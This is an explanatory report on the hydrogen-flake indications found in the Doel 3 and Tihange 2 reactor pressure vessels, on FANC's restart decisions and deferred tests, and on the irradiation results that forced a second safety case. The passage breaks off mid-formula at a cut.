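# The Doel 3 and Tihange 2 reactor restarts and the objections of Belgium's neighbours

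## The two reactors, the flaws and who had the power to decide

Doel 3 and Tihange 2 were two of Belgium's seven nuclear power reactors. In 2012 inspectors found thousands of small flaws in the steel vessels that held the reactor cores, and both plants stayed shut while their operator, Electrabel, worked to show they could run safely. The Belgian regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), approved a restart in May 2013. Electrabel stopped the reactors again in March 2014 after unexpectedly poor test results, and FANC approved a second restart in November 2015. Authorities in Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg objected. Fallout from a severe accident could have crossed their borders, but only Belgium had the power to decide on the restart.

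### The plants and their neighbours

Belgium had two nuclear power sites. Doel, with four reactors, lies on the river Scheldt, close to the Dutch border. Tihange, with three, lies on the Meuse near the town of Huy, about 60 km from Germany according to the German environment ministry (BMUB 2016). Doel 3 and Tihange 2 could each produce about 1,000 megawatts, roughly a third of their site's capacity. Electrabel, a Belgian subsidiary of the French energy group GDF Suez (Engie since 2015), operated both.

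Construction of the two reactors began in 1975. Doel 3 first supplied the grid in 1982 and Tihange 2 in 1983. Under Belgium's nuclear phase-out law of January 2003 each had to close after 40 years, which meant 2022 for Doel 3 and 2023 for Tihange 2, according to FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015). So Electrabel stood to lose about ten years of output from each reactor when the flaws were found, and about seven years by the time of the second approval.

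### Why a pressure vessel must not fail

Doel 3 and Tihange 2 are pressurised water reactors. Water carries heat from the core to steam generators. It reaches about 300°C, and a pressure of about 155 bar, some 150 times that of the atmosphere, keeps it from boiling. The reactor pressure vessel is the steel container that holds the core and this water. Each vessel is 13 metres high and 4.4 metres across, weighs 330 tonnes and has walls up to 20 cm thick. The builders welded it from forged steel rings and lined it with a few millimetres of stainless steel, called cladding, to prevent corrosion. Nearly all the flaws were in the two rings that surround the core, the upper and lower core shells.

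If a pipe breaks in such a plant, emergency systems pump in fresh water. There is no equivalent remedy for a broken vessel, because emergency cooling only works if the vessel holds water. A large crack would let the water out, and the core could then melt. FANC (2013) explained in its provisional report that safety studies do not cover vessel failure, the safety systems cannot cope with it, and the plant was not designed to have its vessel replaced. Safety therefore depends on preventing the vessel from failing, and FANC required Electrabel to demonstrate "with certainty" that both vessels would hold in all circumstances. No engineering argument can literally do that, so in practice the operator has to show a wide margin between the worst load the vessel could face and the load that would break it. The safety case is the document that sets out this argument and its evidence.

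The margin shrinks with age because radiation makes steel brittle. Warm steel stretches before it tears, but cold steel can snap, and a crack in it can spread a long way in an instant. Engineers mark the transition with a temperature called RTNDT (reference temperature for nil-ductility transition), and a lower value is better. Neutrons from the core knock atoms in the vessel wall out of place. As this damage accumulates, the metal becomes less able to stretch and RTNDT rises. During manufacture, the first nozzle shell (the ring to which the main pipes connect) for Doel 3 had too high an RTNDT, so the builders rejected it and used the one intended for Tihange 2.

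During normal operation, the wall is so hot that brittleness is unlikely to matter. The risk is greater during a transient, a change in temperature or pressure that puts a load on the vessel. If a pipe leaks and the emergency pumps inject cold water, the inner face of the wall cools faster than the steel behind it. The hotter steel keeps the inner face from shrinking, which puts it under tension just as it becomes colder and more brittle. The inner face has also absorbed the most radiation. Decades of operation without trouble therefore don't show that a vessel would survive an emergency.

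### How hydrogen flakes form

Molten steel dissolves hydrogen, for instance from moisture, but solid steel can hold much less of it. The gas takes a long time to escape from a large block. If the block cools too soon, hydrogen collects at weak spots inside, and its pressure helps to open small, flat cracks called hydrogen flakes.

The parts of a large ingot that solidify last end up richer in carbon, sulphur and other elements. Forging then stretches these zones into thin streaks, or ghost lines. Electrabel's *Safety Case 2015* (2015) for Doel 3 locates the flakes in these streaks, at tiny inclusions of manganese sulphide. The streaks run along the vessel wall, so the flakes lie almost parallel to its surface. This orientation is favourable because the pressure inside a vessel mostly pulls along the wall and does little to open a crack that lies flat within it.

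Krupp cast the ingots for the rings in Bochum, Germany, under a vacuum meant to keep hydrogen to 1.5 parts per million, and the Rotterdamsche Droogdok Maatschappij (RDM) forged them in the Netherlands. A firm that does both jobs usually forges the steel while it is still hot from casting, but almost all of these ingots cooled to room temperature for the journey to Rotterdam. Flakes can form as steel cools, and the surviving files contain no details of how Krupp controlled the cooling.

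### What the inspectors found in 2012

Inspectors found the flaws while looking for a different defect. French engineers had found cracks just beneath the cladding of a reactor vessel at the Tricastin plant, where the cladding had been welded on with poor heat treatment. Belgium adopted the French check for such cracks, and inspectors first used it at Doel 3 in June 2012, during a planned outage. They sent ultrasound into the innermost 30 mm of the vessel wall and recorded the echoes. They found no cracks like those at Tricastin, but they did detect a great many echoes from the steel itself. Routine inspections concentrated on the welds and had not examined the steel in this way.

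In July, a second inspection covered the full thickness of the wall and confirmed the flaws. The technique was formally qualified for welds but not yet for the base metal, and Electrabel later had to qualify it for that use. Tihange 2 had a vessel of the same design from the same makers, and inspectors found similar flaws there in September.

| | Doel 3 | Tihange 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper core shell | 857 | 1,931 |
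| Lower core shell | 7,205 | 80 |
| Other parts | 87 | 24 |
| Total indications, 2012 | 8,149 | 2,035 |

Most of the flaws measured around a centimetre across, and some more than two. At Doel 3 they reached depths of up to 12 cm from the inner surface of the wall. A more sensitive inspection in 2014 found considerably more. One reactor's lower shell had 7,205 flaws and the other's had 80, although the vessels were identical in design. Electrabel attributed such differences to the size of the ingots and their sulphur and hydrogen content.

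The figures count indications, which are ultrasonic signals that suggest a flaw. Under the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which Belgium applies in adapted form, a flaw is a defect only if its size, position or other properties require rejection of the part. Thousands of indications are therefore not necessarily thousands of defects. On its web page *Hydrogen inclusions*, Electrabel also said the media were wrong to speak of "cracks". That claim is hard to defend, because a flake is a small internal crack and BMUB described the flakes that way. The company's point about timing was stronger, because "crack" suggests wear and these flaws probably formed during manufacture.

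The flaws probably date from the manufacture of the rings, but this is uncertain because the factory files do not mention them. In the 1970s an inspector moved an ultrasonic probe over each ring by hand and wrote down the result, and every ring in the finished vessels passed. RDM knew about flakes, however, and had rejected a ring for Tihange 2 because of them. AIB-Vinçotte, the authorised inspection body, thought it likely that many of the indications should have appeared in the reports, and foreign experts judged that the equipment of the time could have detected them. One interim report on the upper core shell of Doel 3 records a large area of indications that is missing from the final report. Some evidence suggests that the interim report was filed under the wrong ring and actually concerned the lower shell, where the 2012 inspection found most of the flaws.

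Either the flakes had been there from the start and the inspectors had missed or omitted them, or they had appeared during operation and might still be growing. FANC conceded in January 2013 that the manufacturing files alone could not show which was true, and judged from metallurgical evidence that the flakes had most likely formed at the factory. Its director-general, Jan Bens, told Belgian members of parliament that 8,000 indications did not in themselves breach the construction code. He added that his gut feeling was that this was a very high number. Joseph George, one of the members, recorded this remark in his account of the March 2013 hearing, which is the annex to Bercy Slegers's committee report *De problematiek van de foutindicaties van de reactoren* (2013).

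### Who decided

In Belgium the burden of proof lay with the operator, Electrabel. It had to write the safety case, with help from two sister companies and outside laboratories, and its internal safety department had to review it separately. AIB-Vinçotte checked the vessel inspections and compliance with the code. Bel V, FANC's technical subsidiary, reviewed the safety demonstration as a whole, but relied on AIB-Vinçotte for the ultrasonics. FANC's final report of May 2013 likewise left the verification of inspection procedures to AIB-Vinçotte (FANC 2013). FANC weighed the reviews and made the decision.

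Electrabel could shut down a reactor on its own initiative, as it did in March 2014. But it needed approval to restart Doel 3 and Tihange 2, and FANC could attach conditions to that approval.

For a time, it was unclear whether the Belgian government also had a say. In November 2012 the interior minister, Joëlle Milquet, told parliament that FANC would report first and the government would then decide. FANC's diagram of the procedure, published in January 2013, still ended with a decision by the "political authorities". By July 2013, after the first restart, the government held that the decision had been FANC's. In a committee debate that month, which Slegers recorded, Kristof Calvo, a Green member, called this a political U-turn. Milquet replied that the Greens had supported an independent regulator and that it was odd of Calvo to be surprised when it decided independently. She said the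 government could legally only take note of FANC's decision. Calvo answered that governments had themselves decided how long Belgium's older reactors could run.

Her later account fits what happened, since FANC took both restart decisions. Calvo still had a point about consistency. Governments had set reactor lifetimes, so nuclear operation was not a matter for the regulator alone. Some ambiguity remained in 2016, when BMUB named FANC as responsible for nuclear safety and the Belgian interior minister as responsible in the last resort. The ambiguity mattered to the neighbours because they needed to know whom they could usefully ask. In April 2016 Germany requested a temporary shutdown from a government whose predecessor had told parliament that the law left the decision to FANC.

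No foreign authority had a vote in the decision, but FANC kept other countries informed. It notified foreign regulators in July 2012, held an international meeting in Brussels that August and set up three working groups on inspection methods, metallurgy and fracture mechanics. Experts from eleven other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, attended the first session in October. Luxembourg, which has no reactors, is not listed among them. The experts could ask questions and give advice, but FANC did not ask them to reach a consensus, and it reserved the final evaluation for the Belgian authorities. Germany's BMUB acknowledged that FANC was responsible for assessing the two plants and deciding on their operation.

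### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2012 | Inspectors find flaw indications at Doel 3, and the reactor stays shut |
| July 2012 | A second inspection confirms them; FANC informs foreign regulators |
| September 2012 | Inspectors find similar indications at Tihange 2, which also stays shut |
| 5 December 2012 | Electrabel submits a safety case for each reactor |
| 30 January 2013 | FANC publishes its provisional report and sets requirements for a restart |
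| April 2013 | Electrabel submits additions to both safety cases |
| 17 May 2013 | FANC approves the first restart |
| June 2013 | Both reactors resume operation |
| March 2014 | Electrabel stops both reactors after unexpected test results |
| 28 October 2015 | Electrabel submits the final versions of two new safety cases |
| 17 November 2015 | FANC announces its approval of the second restart |
| December 2015 | Tihange 2 returns to the grid |
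| January 2016 | Doel 3 returns to the grid |
| April 2016 | Germany asks Belgium to take both reactors offline temporarily |
| September 2022 | Doel 3 closes permanently |
| January 2023 | Tihange 2 closes permanently |

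## Deciding which questions must be answered before a restart

In December 2012 Electrabel argued that both reactors could restart immediately. FANC did not accept this, but it also saw no grounds for closing them permanently. Its reviewers had raised open questions about the flaws and the steel, and FANC had to decide which ones Electrabel must answer before a restart and which could wait. It had to weigh keeping two large plants idle for tests that might turn out to be formalities against running them on unchecked assumptions about a part that must not fail.

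### The 16 requirements

In its provisional report of 30 January 2013, FANC set 16 requirements for Electrabel. Electrabel had to meet 11 "short-term" requirements before a restart. The other five, called "mid-term", could wait until after the restart, but Electrabel had to meet them before the reactors came back from their next refuelling outages, planned for April and May 2014. The count is the same in FANC's technical note of 1 February, *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels of Doel 3 and Tihange* (2013), and in its final report of May 2013.

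| No. | What Electrabel had to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check whether small imperfections under the cladding of Tihange 2 were hydrogen flakes | Before restart |
| 2 | Show that no critical flakes were likely in areas ultrasound could not inspect | Before restart |
| 3 | Show that the inspection could detect steeply tilted flaws | Before restart |
| 4 | Cut open and report on flaws that returned an echo from an angled beam | Before restart |
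| 5 | Check the sizing of flaws partly hidden behind others | Before restart |
| 6 | Measure the tilt of flaws in a test block with the method used on the vessels | Before restart |
| 9 | Test the strength and toughness of steel containing flakes | Before restart |
| 10 | Measure the hydrogen still present in flaked steel | Before restart |
| 14 | Calculate the effect of tilted flaws that the inspection might have missed | Before restart |
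| 15 | Test larger samples containing flakes | Before restart |
| 16 | Put both vessels through a load test | Before restart |
| 7 | Fully qualify the ultrasonic inspection method | After restart |
| 8 | Inspect the vessels again for flaw growth | After restart |
| 11 | Test irradiated steel containing flakes | After restart |
| 12 | Study the steel around the flakes at microscopic scale | After restart |
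| 13 | Study how long exposure to heat affects the streaked zones of the steel | After restart |

Electrabel relied on VB395, a forged steam generator shell, for the tests on flaked steel. The French manufacturer Areva had rejected the shell in early 2012 because it was full of hydrogen flakes.

Electrabel submitted an action plan on 4 February and FANC approved it three days later. By the end of April the company had reported on both reactors, and Electrabel (2013) again asked for an immediate restart of Doel 3. On 17 May FANC concluded that Electrabel had resolved all the short-term concerns and that both reactors could restart safely.

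FANC's approval also relied on some precautions. Electrabel would heat and cool the vessels more slowly during start-up and shutdown. At Doel 3 it would keep the emergency cooling water at 30°C, so that an injection would chill the wall less. After any severe transient, inspectors would have to examine the vessel again before the reactor could restart.

In its *Synthesis Report DOEL176* (2013) on Doel 3, the inspection body AIB-Vinçotte accepted all 11 answers but asked for more work on five. FANC later listed six such follow-ups, all with the same deadline as the mid-term requirements. So when the reactors restarted in June 2013, Electrabel still had 11 pieces of work to finish, although only five of the original requirements were officially open.

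### A test before restart: loading the vessels

Requirement 16 was the only one that involved loading the actual vessels. Electrabel raised the pressure to 177.4 bar in Doel 3 and 178.3 bar in Tihange 2, more than 10% above the highest pressure in their most recent operating cycles. A crack that grows under load gives off bursts of sound, so technicians listened with acoustic sensors. FANC had decided in advance that a vessel would pass if no new cracks formed and no existing ones grew.

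The sensors picked up nothing that called for further investigation, and Mistras Group, a specialist company, reviewed the recordings and agreed. Inspectors then repeated the ultrasonic examination of the most affected shells and found that the number and size of the indications matched those of 2012.

It made sense to require this test first because Electrabel could do it within weeks, it involved the real steel, and a failure would have been hard to explain away. But it could answer only a narrow question. FANC wanted to know whether the vessels had some unexpected weakness, and said that the test was not meant to confirm the safety calculations. Bel V's *Flaw indications in the RPVs of Doel 3 and Tihange 2* (2013) explains that such a test should in theory reproduce the most severe loads, but that in practice only a pressure test was possible.

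Those loads come from emergency injections of cold water. Operating limits allow full pressure only once the vessel has reached about 140 to 150°C, so a pressure test loads the steel only when it is warm. Passing the test was therefore weak evidence that the vessel would withstand an emergency injection.

The test's sensors could locate a sound only to within a sixth of the vessel's circumference, and AIB-Vinçotte wanted further evidence that the acoustic technique was effective. FANC let Electrabel supply that evidence after the restart and closed the item in April 2014, after both reactors had shut down again. The repeat ultrasonic inspection could show that the flaws had not changed under pressure, but not that the 2012 method had measured them correctly.

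### A test left for later: irradiated steel with flakes

The safety calculations needed a value of RTNDT for each vessel after 40 years of operation. Electrabel predicted it with a French formula that estimates radiation damage from the dose and the chemistry of the steel. The formula did not account for flakes, so the company added 50°C to cover any effect of the flakes and the streaks around them. A larger allowance is more cautious because a higher RTNDT is worse.

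By May 2013 Electrabel could account for 42°C of the 50°C.

| Effect | Allowance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steel between the flakes is more brittle than steel away from them | About 11°C | Tests on unirradiated VB395 |
| Steel at the edge of a flake is more brittle still | About 14°C | Tests on unirradiated VB395 |
| Radiation may do more damage in the streaked zones | Up to 17°C | Calculation with the formula |
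| Total | 42°C | |

None of these figures came from a test on irradiated steel with flakes. Requirement 11 was meant to fill that gap. FANC had noted in January that there was little experimental data on flaked steel and even less on irradiated flaked steel.

Neither the February note nor the May report explains why FANC let this test wait, but the circumstances suggest several reasons. Electrabel had no flaked samples from the vessels. Operators keep samples of vessel steel inside the reactor to track embrittlement, but those for Doel 3 and Tihange 2 came from parts of the forgings far from the flaked zones, and cutting new samples would have ruined the vessels. VB395 was the only flaked steel available, and it had never been in a reactor, so Electrabel would have to irradiate it in BR2, a Belgian research reactor.

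The available evidence also supported the allowance. The samples from the two reactors had aged no faster than the formula predicted, and flakes had only a modest effect on the toughness of unirradiated VB395. FANC recalled in 2015 that it had judged the allowance cautious enough on the basis of such tests and theoretical considerations, and had asked for the irradiation programme to confirm that judgement.

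The lack of vessel samples is a weaker reason for delaying the test than it seems. It made any test less representative, but waiting would not have produced better samples. Electrabel eventually tested VB395, which it already had in early 2013. A single irradiation campaign in BR2 in February 2014 gave the samples a dose equivalent to more than 40 years in a power reactor, and the first results came in March. Preparing the samples and booking the reactor would have added only months.

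### The two surprises of early 2014

The first bad result came from requirement 7, the qualification of the inspection method. Electrabel scanned a block of VB395 with the 2012 procedure, cut it open and compared the scan results with the actual flaws. In February 2014 it told the authorities that the procedure had made a significant number of flaws look smaller than they were.

Part of the problem was that the software placed the edge of a flaw where the echo fell to half its strength, so it could leave out parts of the flaw that reflected poorly. AIB-Vinçotte also concluded that the old procedure could not detect flaws tilted by up to 16° with the desired confidence, especially at the far end of each probe's range. With a corrected procedure, inspectors reported about 60% more indications than in 2012, and the indications were larger on average. Some of the increase in size arose because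 the new method merged neighbouring flaws.

This undermined the safety case because Electrabel had used flaw sizes that were now in doubt to calculate whether each flaw could start to spread.

The second result came from requirement 11. In March 2014 laboratory staff broke the irradiated samples of VB395, the steel Electrabel had chosen to represent the vessels, and found them far more brittle than the formula and its allowance predicted. A second irradiation campaign that spring confirmed the effect. Electrabel and FANC later regarded VB395 as an outlier whose behaviour the vessels probably did not share, but nobody could have known that in March 2014.

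Electrabel shut both reactors that month, about nine months after they had restarted. It had kept them running after the February finding, and FANC links the decision to stop immediately to the March result. The shutdown began only weeks before the planned outages, but it lasted until the end of 2015.

### What a reviewer could have seen in May 2013

A careful reader of the technical reviews could have seen that the allowance left little room for a surprise, though nobody could have predicted how brittle VB395 would become. Electrabel thought it needed no extra margin for applying results from VB395 to the vessels. Bel V thought a margin was needed, but judged that the remaining 8°C was "likely sufficient".

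Even the 8°C margin was doubtful. The toughness results for steel between the flakes varied widely, and Bel V had asked Electrabel to analyse them as two groups. About half the material was some 30°C worse than the unflaked steel used for comparison. Using this more cautious figure, Bel V put the total at 42°C for the most critical flaws and 47°C where the radiation dose was highest. Its conclusion cited 42°C but wrongly attached that figure to the highest dose, where Bel V's own calculation left a margin of only 3°C.

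Denys, Noels and colleagues (2013), four Belgian professors who reviewed the first safety case on FANC's behalf, had given an earlier warning in *Report of the National Scientific Expert Group on the RPVD3T2*. They generally found the toughness estimates cautious, but noted that the thin streaks in the steel might contain more phosphorus than Electrabel had assumed, in which case the allowance might need to exceed 50°C. The only study they cited on this effect had found a shift of about 80°C at a low radiation dose, but only about 40°C at high doses.

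That warning deserves only limited credit. The group accepted the 50°C allowance in spring 2013, after the additional tests. The VB395 result did not prove the professors right about phosphorus, because nobody had identified its cause by November 2015. But the professors had warned that the allowance might not cover radiation damage in the streaks, and no one had tested this by the time of the restart.

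Denys and colleagues had stronger doubts about the inspection. They wrote in January that a restart would be justified only if experts confirmed that the real flaws were no worse than the reported ones. They also warned that caution in one part of the analysis could not make up for too little in another. FANC relied on AIB-Vinçotte for that confirmation, but there was little new evidence. To check the inspection for the short-term requirements, Electrabel had cut open two steeply tilted flaws, three that returned an angled echo, and two samples with several flakes each. The sizing errors were found only when it cut open about 100 flakes for the full qualification.

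Electrabel also pulled apart two bars of VB395, each 25 mm thick, that contained tilted flakes. At room temperature the steel should have stretched and torn, but both bars broke mostly in a brittle way. Bel V saw that this could call into question the method of representing the flakes by a shift in temperature, and it discussed further tests with Electrabel on 7 May. Electrabel tested four more samples, the first two of which it had mistakenly cut in the wrong direction. All four were tough enough to satisfy Bel V, whose report is dated 15 May, two days before FANC's approval. Bel V still had reservations about how the two bars had broken, and it named a further test, at about 100°C, that could resolve them.

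Before FANC approved the restart, it had criticism of its conditions from outside the review as well as doubts from its own reviewers. The European Parliament's Green group, Greens/EFA, commissioned a study after Electrabel announced its restart plans in December 2012. The group's *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in Belgian Nuclear Plants Doel-3 and Tihange-2* calls the restart hazardous because local thermal stress might make a crack grow suddenly. An updated Greens/EFA study commented on FANC's provisional report while Electrabel's tests were still under way.

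### Whether the conditions worked

The case for FANC is that its conditions worked, and that a regulator waiting for every possible test would never approve anything. FANC had evidence for the 50°C allowance but still required a test that could prove the allowance wrong, and it set a deadline so that Electrabel could not put off the work indefinitely. Both errors came to light within a year, and the reactors stopped. In the meantime, the precautions made a severe shock to the vessel somewhat less likely, and the vessels had not yet received the 40-year dose assumed in the calculations.

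The objection to restarting before the later test is that the restart relied on the assumption the test was supposed to check. If the vessels had behaved like VB395, they would have run for nine months with a smaller margin than FANC believed. They would probably have survived normal operation. The danger was an emergency injection of cold water, which could have happened at any time.

The second view is more convincing for the irradiation test, Requirement 11. The vessels had already absorbed some 30 years of radiation, so any extra brittleness was there on the day of the restart. Running the reactors could not help detect it, and it exposed people to the risk while the test results were pending. Requirement 8 did depend on running the reactors, because inspectors can only find out whether flaws grow in service by comparing the vessels before and after a period of operation. Even the nine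 months proved too short for firm evidence of no growth, as FANC acknowledged in 2015.

Deferring the test also brought Belgium only a small benefit, nine months of electricity from two reactors. If Electrabel had tested the irradiated samples first, the bad result would have come while the reactors were still shut, and the investigation that followed would have kept them shut.

Deferring full qualification of the inspection is easier to defend. The 2012 method had reliably shown that the flakes existed, and a complete qualification was a large job. Still, FANC could have asked Electrabel to cut open more flakes before the restart. VB395 had plenty, and the professors had made accurate sizing a condition of their support.

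FANC also left a gap in the deferred requirements. It had set a pass mark for the load test, but for the irradiated steel it required only that Electrabel draw up "a further experimental program". It stated no limit on embrittlement and did not require the reactors to stop if the samples exceeded one. When the result came in, Electrabel made the immediate decision to shut down.

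## Testing whether the vessels were safe

Two unexpected findings in early 2014 left Electrabel without a usable safety case, because they cast doubt on the sizes of the flaws and the brittleness of the steel around them. Over the next 19 months, the company inspected both vessels again, irradiated more steel and recalculated the risk from every flaw. Different steps of its new argument relied on measurements of the vessels, tests of similar steel, or calculation.

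| Question | Main basis | What would have broken the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many flakes are there, and how large? | Measurement | Real flakes larger than the ultrasound indicated |
| Have they grown? | Measurement | A flake larger in 2014 than in 2012 at the same settings |
| How brittle will the steel be after 40 years? | Analogy with other steel | Vessel steel that radiation damages even more than VB395 |
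| Could a flake start to spread? | Calculation | Forces on the flakes well above those in the models |
| Could pressure alone burst the vessel? | Calculation | Cracks linking flakes through the wall |
| Could repeated loads enlarge the flakes? | Calculation | A cause of growth other than fatigue |

### Checking the ultrasound against real flakes

An ultrasonic inspection works much like sonar. A transducer sends a pulse into the steel, a flake reflects some of it, and the delay before the echo returns gives the flake's depth. Inspectors can trace the flake's outline by moving the transducer over the surface. They cannot tell from the echoes alone whether the outline is right, so the surest check is to cut the steel open.

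Electrabel did this with about 100 flakes in VB395, the rejected French forging. Intercontrôle, Areva's inspection arm, ran the qualification under a European standard method. The team also simulated how features such as a flake's stepped surface affect the echo.

In response to the results, analysts corrected how the software sized flaws and switched to a more sensitive transducer for the steel just beneath the cladding. They also lowered the echo strength above which inspectors report an indication, because a tilted flake sends much of the pulse off to one side. According to Bel V's *Safety Evaluation Report* (2015), the new procedure could detect, with high confidence, flakes of at least 6 mm tilted by up to 16°. A further search with an angled transducer found no flakes tilted by more than 16°.

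| | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Doel 3, indications in the core shells | 8,062 | 13,047 |
| Doel 3, average size (lower shell) | 10.1 mm | 17.0 mm |
| Doel 3, greatest length along the vessel's axis (lower shell) | 68 mm | 179 mm |
| Tihange 2, indications in the core shells | 2,011 | About 3,200 |

The last figure is an estimate, because Bel V gave the increase at Tihange 2 as about 60%. It gave no separate sizes for that reactor, but reported that the average size of the indications had risen by a factor of about 1.5.

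The indications in the table add up to about 16,200, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that analysed the vessels for FANC, referred to 18,000 detected flaws in the two reactors. Electrabel also treated 305 small imperfections between the cladding and the steel as if they were flakes, which brings the total to about 16,550. FANC quotes the 18,000 without a breakdown, so the remaining gap of about 1,450 is unexplained. It is more likely to come from rounding or a different way of counting than from additional damage, because Oak Ridge worked from Electrabel's flaw data and did no inspections of its own.

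### Why more indications did not mean growth

Growth of the flakes during the nine months of operation would also have produced a longer list of larger flaws. To rule this out, Electrabel reprocessed the raw recordings from 2012 and 2014, using the corrected sizing method and the old reporting thresholds for both. It paired each indication from 2014 with its counterpart from 2012. When an indication had no counterpart, analysts looked for a weaker echo at the same place. No flaw had changed by more than the tolerances set in advance.

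Analysts also found more and larger indications when they applied the new procedure to the 2012 recordings, which were made before the restart. This suggested that the increase came from the new procedure rather than from flaws growing during operation.

In the first 10 mm of steel beneath the cladding of Doel 3's lower shell, the number of indications had roughly doubled. Bel V had expected few new ones there, because lowering the threshold on a test block had raised the count only from nine to ten. At its request, Electrabel examined two typical sectors of the shell and found 104 new indications with echoes strong enough to pass the old threshold. The new transducer, not the lower threshold, had therefore revealed them. The new indications were scattered across the shell, averaged about half the size of the old ones and never exceeded 24 mm, so they did not look like old flakes that had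 grown.

Metallurgists consider a single flake of more than about 25 to 30 mm practically impossible, so an indication of 179 mm had to be either a cluster of separate flakes or a set of flakes that had joined up. Electrabel found several distinct peaks within the largest echoes, as a cluster would produce. Inspectors also saw none of the smooth new rims that would have formed if flakes had spread in service, and which would have reflected much more strongly than the original stepped surfaces.

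The inspectors also used eight transducers angled at 45° to search for cracks connecting flakes at different depths, and found no significant ones. This mattered more than the number of flakes, because separate flakes lie parallel to the wall's surface and weaken it little, while connected flakes would form a crack through it.

The damage had always been worse than Electrabel had thought, so none of this restored the position of 2013. In the shallow layer of Doel 3's lower shell, the most common distance between neighbouring flaws fell from 10–15 mm to 5–10 mm. Bel V asked for a comparison of the two inspections under the 2012 assumptions, with each flaw treated separately. In that comparison, the number of Doel 3 flaws above half the size that the engineering code accepts rose from 4 to 19, and two of the 19 exceeded the acceptable size.

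### Two flaked steels that behaved differently

Nobody could cut a piece of flaked steel out of the vessels, so Electrabel had to judge its brittleness from other steels. The company's laboratories carried out more than 1,500 tests, including some on samples from four irradiation campaigns in the Belgian research reactor BR2.

| Campaign | Main samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | VB395 | Far more brittle than predicted |
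| April–May 2014 | VB395; flake-free steel from Doel 3 | VB395 result confirmed; Doel 3 steel as predicted |
| July–August 2014 | Samples at a lower dose | Extra embrittlement of VB395 rises steadily with dose |
| February 2015 | KS02, a German forging with flakes | As predicted |

A radiation dose equivalent to 40 years of operation raised the transition temperature of VB395 by about 50°C more than the older French formula predicted. This excess was as large as the whole allowance for flakes in the 2013 safety case.

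Laboratory staff compared two sets of irradiated samples to test whether the flakes had made the steel brittle. In one set, cut from the steel between flakes, the break started from an artificial crack. In the other, it started from a real flake. Both sets had become about equally brittle, so the cause was a change in the steel around the flakes, not the flakes themselves.

Heating irradiated steel at 450°C for 150 hours should undo normal radiation damage. In samples of VB395 whose transition temperature had risen by 120°C, it reversed only 41°C of the rise, roughly what the newer French formula predicts. A second process probably caused the rest. Electrabel was left with two possible explanations: impurities gathering around carbide particles, or a weakening of martensite, a hard and brittle form of steel common in the streaks where flakes form. It could not show that either was the cause.

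The other flaked steel, KS02, was a forging for the flange of a large German reactor vessel. The manufacturer's inspectors found numerous flaws in it, and it was scrapped in 1971. German researchers later irradiated samples of it in a programme on manufacturing defects. In 2012 Electrabel described the flaws as cavities left when the steel solidified, but in 2014 it searched the archives, examined leftover pieces and concluded that the flaws were hydrogen flakes. Both the old German results and the new ones from BR2 were in line with predictions.

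KS02 therefore shows that radiation does not always do extra damage to flaked steel. Bel V pointed out that flaking might still make steel susceptible to such damage, which some other condition then sets off. To rule this out, Electrabel would have needed a steel that showed the extra damage but had no flakes. The flake-free top of VB395 came close, because under radiation it showed the same gradual loss of resistance to brittle cracking at microscopic scale as the flaked part, but its transition temperature rose normally.

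Electrabel concluded that VB395 was an outlier and that the vessels would behave like KS02. The evidence favoured this view, but the comparison with KS02 was imperfect. KS02 is a different grade of steel, to which the French formula does not strictly apply. The irradiated samples from Doel 3 came from the nozzle shell and the upper core shell, while most flakes were in Doel 3's lower shell and Tihange 2's upper shell. Bel V also found nothing in the composition, grain or heat treatment of VB395 and KS02 that would have predicted which of them radiation would damage more, so nobody could show from the factory records which of the two the vessels resembled.

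### The formula for brittleness

Electrabel's way out was to assume the bad case. It dropped the fixed allowance of 50°C and calculated the reference temperature of each shell from five terms:

RTNDT = RTNDT,init + ΔRTNDT,init,segr + ΔRTNDT,RSE-M + ΔRTNDT,VB395 + M

| Term | What it stands for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| RTNDT,init | Reference temperature of the new steel, which the forge measured on a piece cut from the end of the ring | Differs by ring |
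| ΔRTNDT,init,segr | Lower toughness of the streaked steel before any irradiation | 10°C |
| ΔRTNDT,RSE-M | Normal radiation damage, from a French formula published in 2010 | Rises with dose |
| ΔRTNDT,VB395 | The damage to VB395 beyond what the French formula predicts | Rises with dose |
| M | Allowance for uncertainty in the other terms | About 27°C |

The two radiation terms have the same form, a factor multiplied by Φ^0.59, where Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre of steel. The factor for normal damage depends on the copper, phosphorus and nickel in the steel. Electrabel derived the factor for the VB395 term from the BR2 results. Because the exponent is below one, damage builds up more slowly over time, and doubling the dose increases it by only about half.

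M is twice the combined standard deviation of the first three terms, or 2 × √(8.3² + 5² + 9.3²) ≈ 27°C. M includes no uncertainty for the VB395 term because Bel V reasoned that one unusual forging cannot give a meaningful average and spread. Bel V preferred to treat the value from the forging's flaked part, the worst measured, as an upper limit.

The new formula is stricter than the old one only at high doses. The old formula added 50°C from the first day of operation, whereas the VB395 term in the new one starts at zero. This makes physical sense, since the extra brittleness of VB395 appeared only under radiation. The new formula therefore gives a lower result until the dose reaches about 4 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre for Doel 3 and 4.5 × 10¹⁹ for Tihange 2.

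For the end of the 40-year lifetime, the formula gives these results for the worst shell of each vessel:

| | Highest RTNDT | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doel 3 | 115.2°C | 132°C | 16.8°C |
| Tihange 2 | 116.3°C | 132°C | 15.7°C |

The 132°C limit comes from American rules on thermal shock, which Belgium applied to both reactors. It is the value below which the operator does not have to carry out a special analysis of thermal shock, not the point at which a vessel breaks.

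The margin is only about 16°C if the vessel steel behaves like VB395, but much wider if it behaves like KS02, because the VB395 term is then unnecessary. Bel V took the first possibility seriously enough to classify the term as an allowance for missing knowledge rather than extra caution. A further unexpected effect less than half as large as the one in VB395 would have put both vessels over the limit.

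### Could any flake start to spread?

The 132°C limit applies to a vessel as a whole and does not account for individual flakes. To assess those, Electrabel compared the driving force on a crack with the toughness of the steel. The driving force, or stress intensity factor, measures how strongly a load stresses the steel at the edge of a crack. Toughness is the driving force the steel can withstand before the crack starts to spread.

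Since a flake lies almost flat in the wall, a load makes its faces slide as well as pulling them apart. Electrabel combined the effects in one number:

K_eq = √(K_I² + K_II² + K_III² / (1 − ν))

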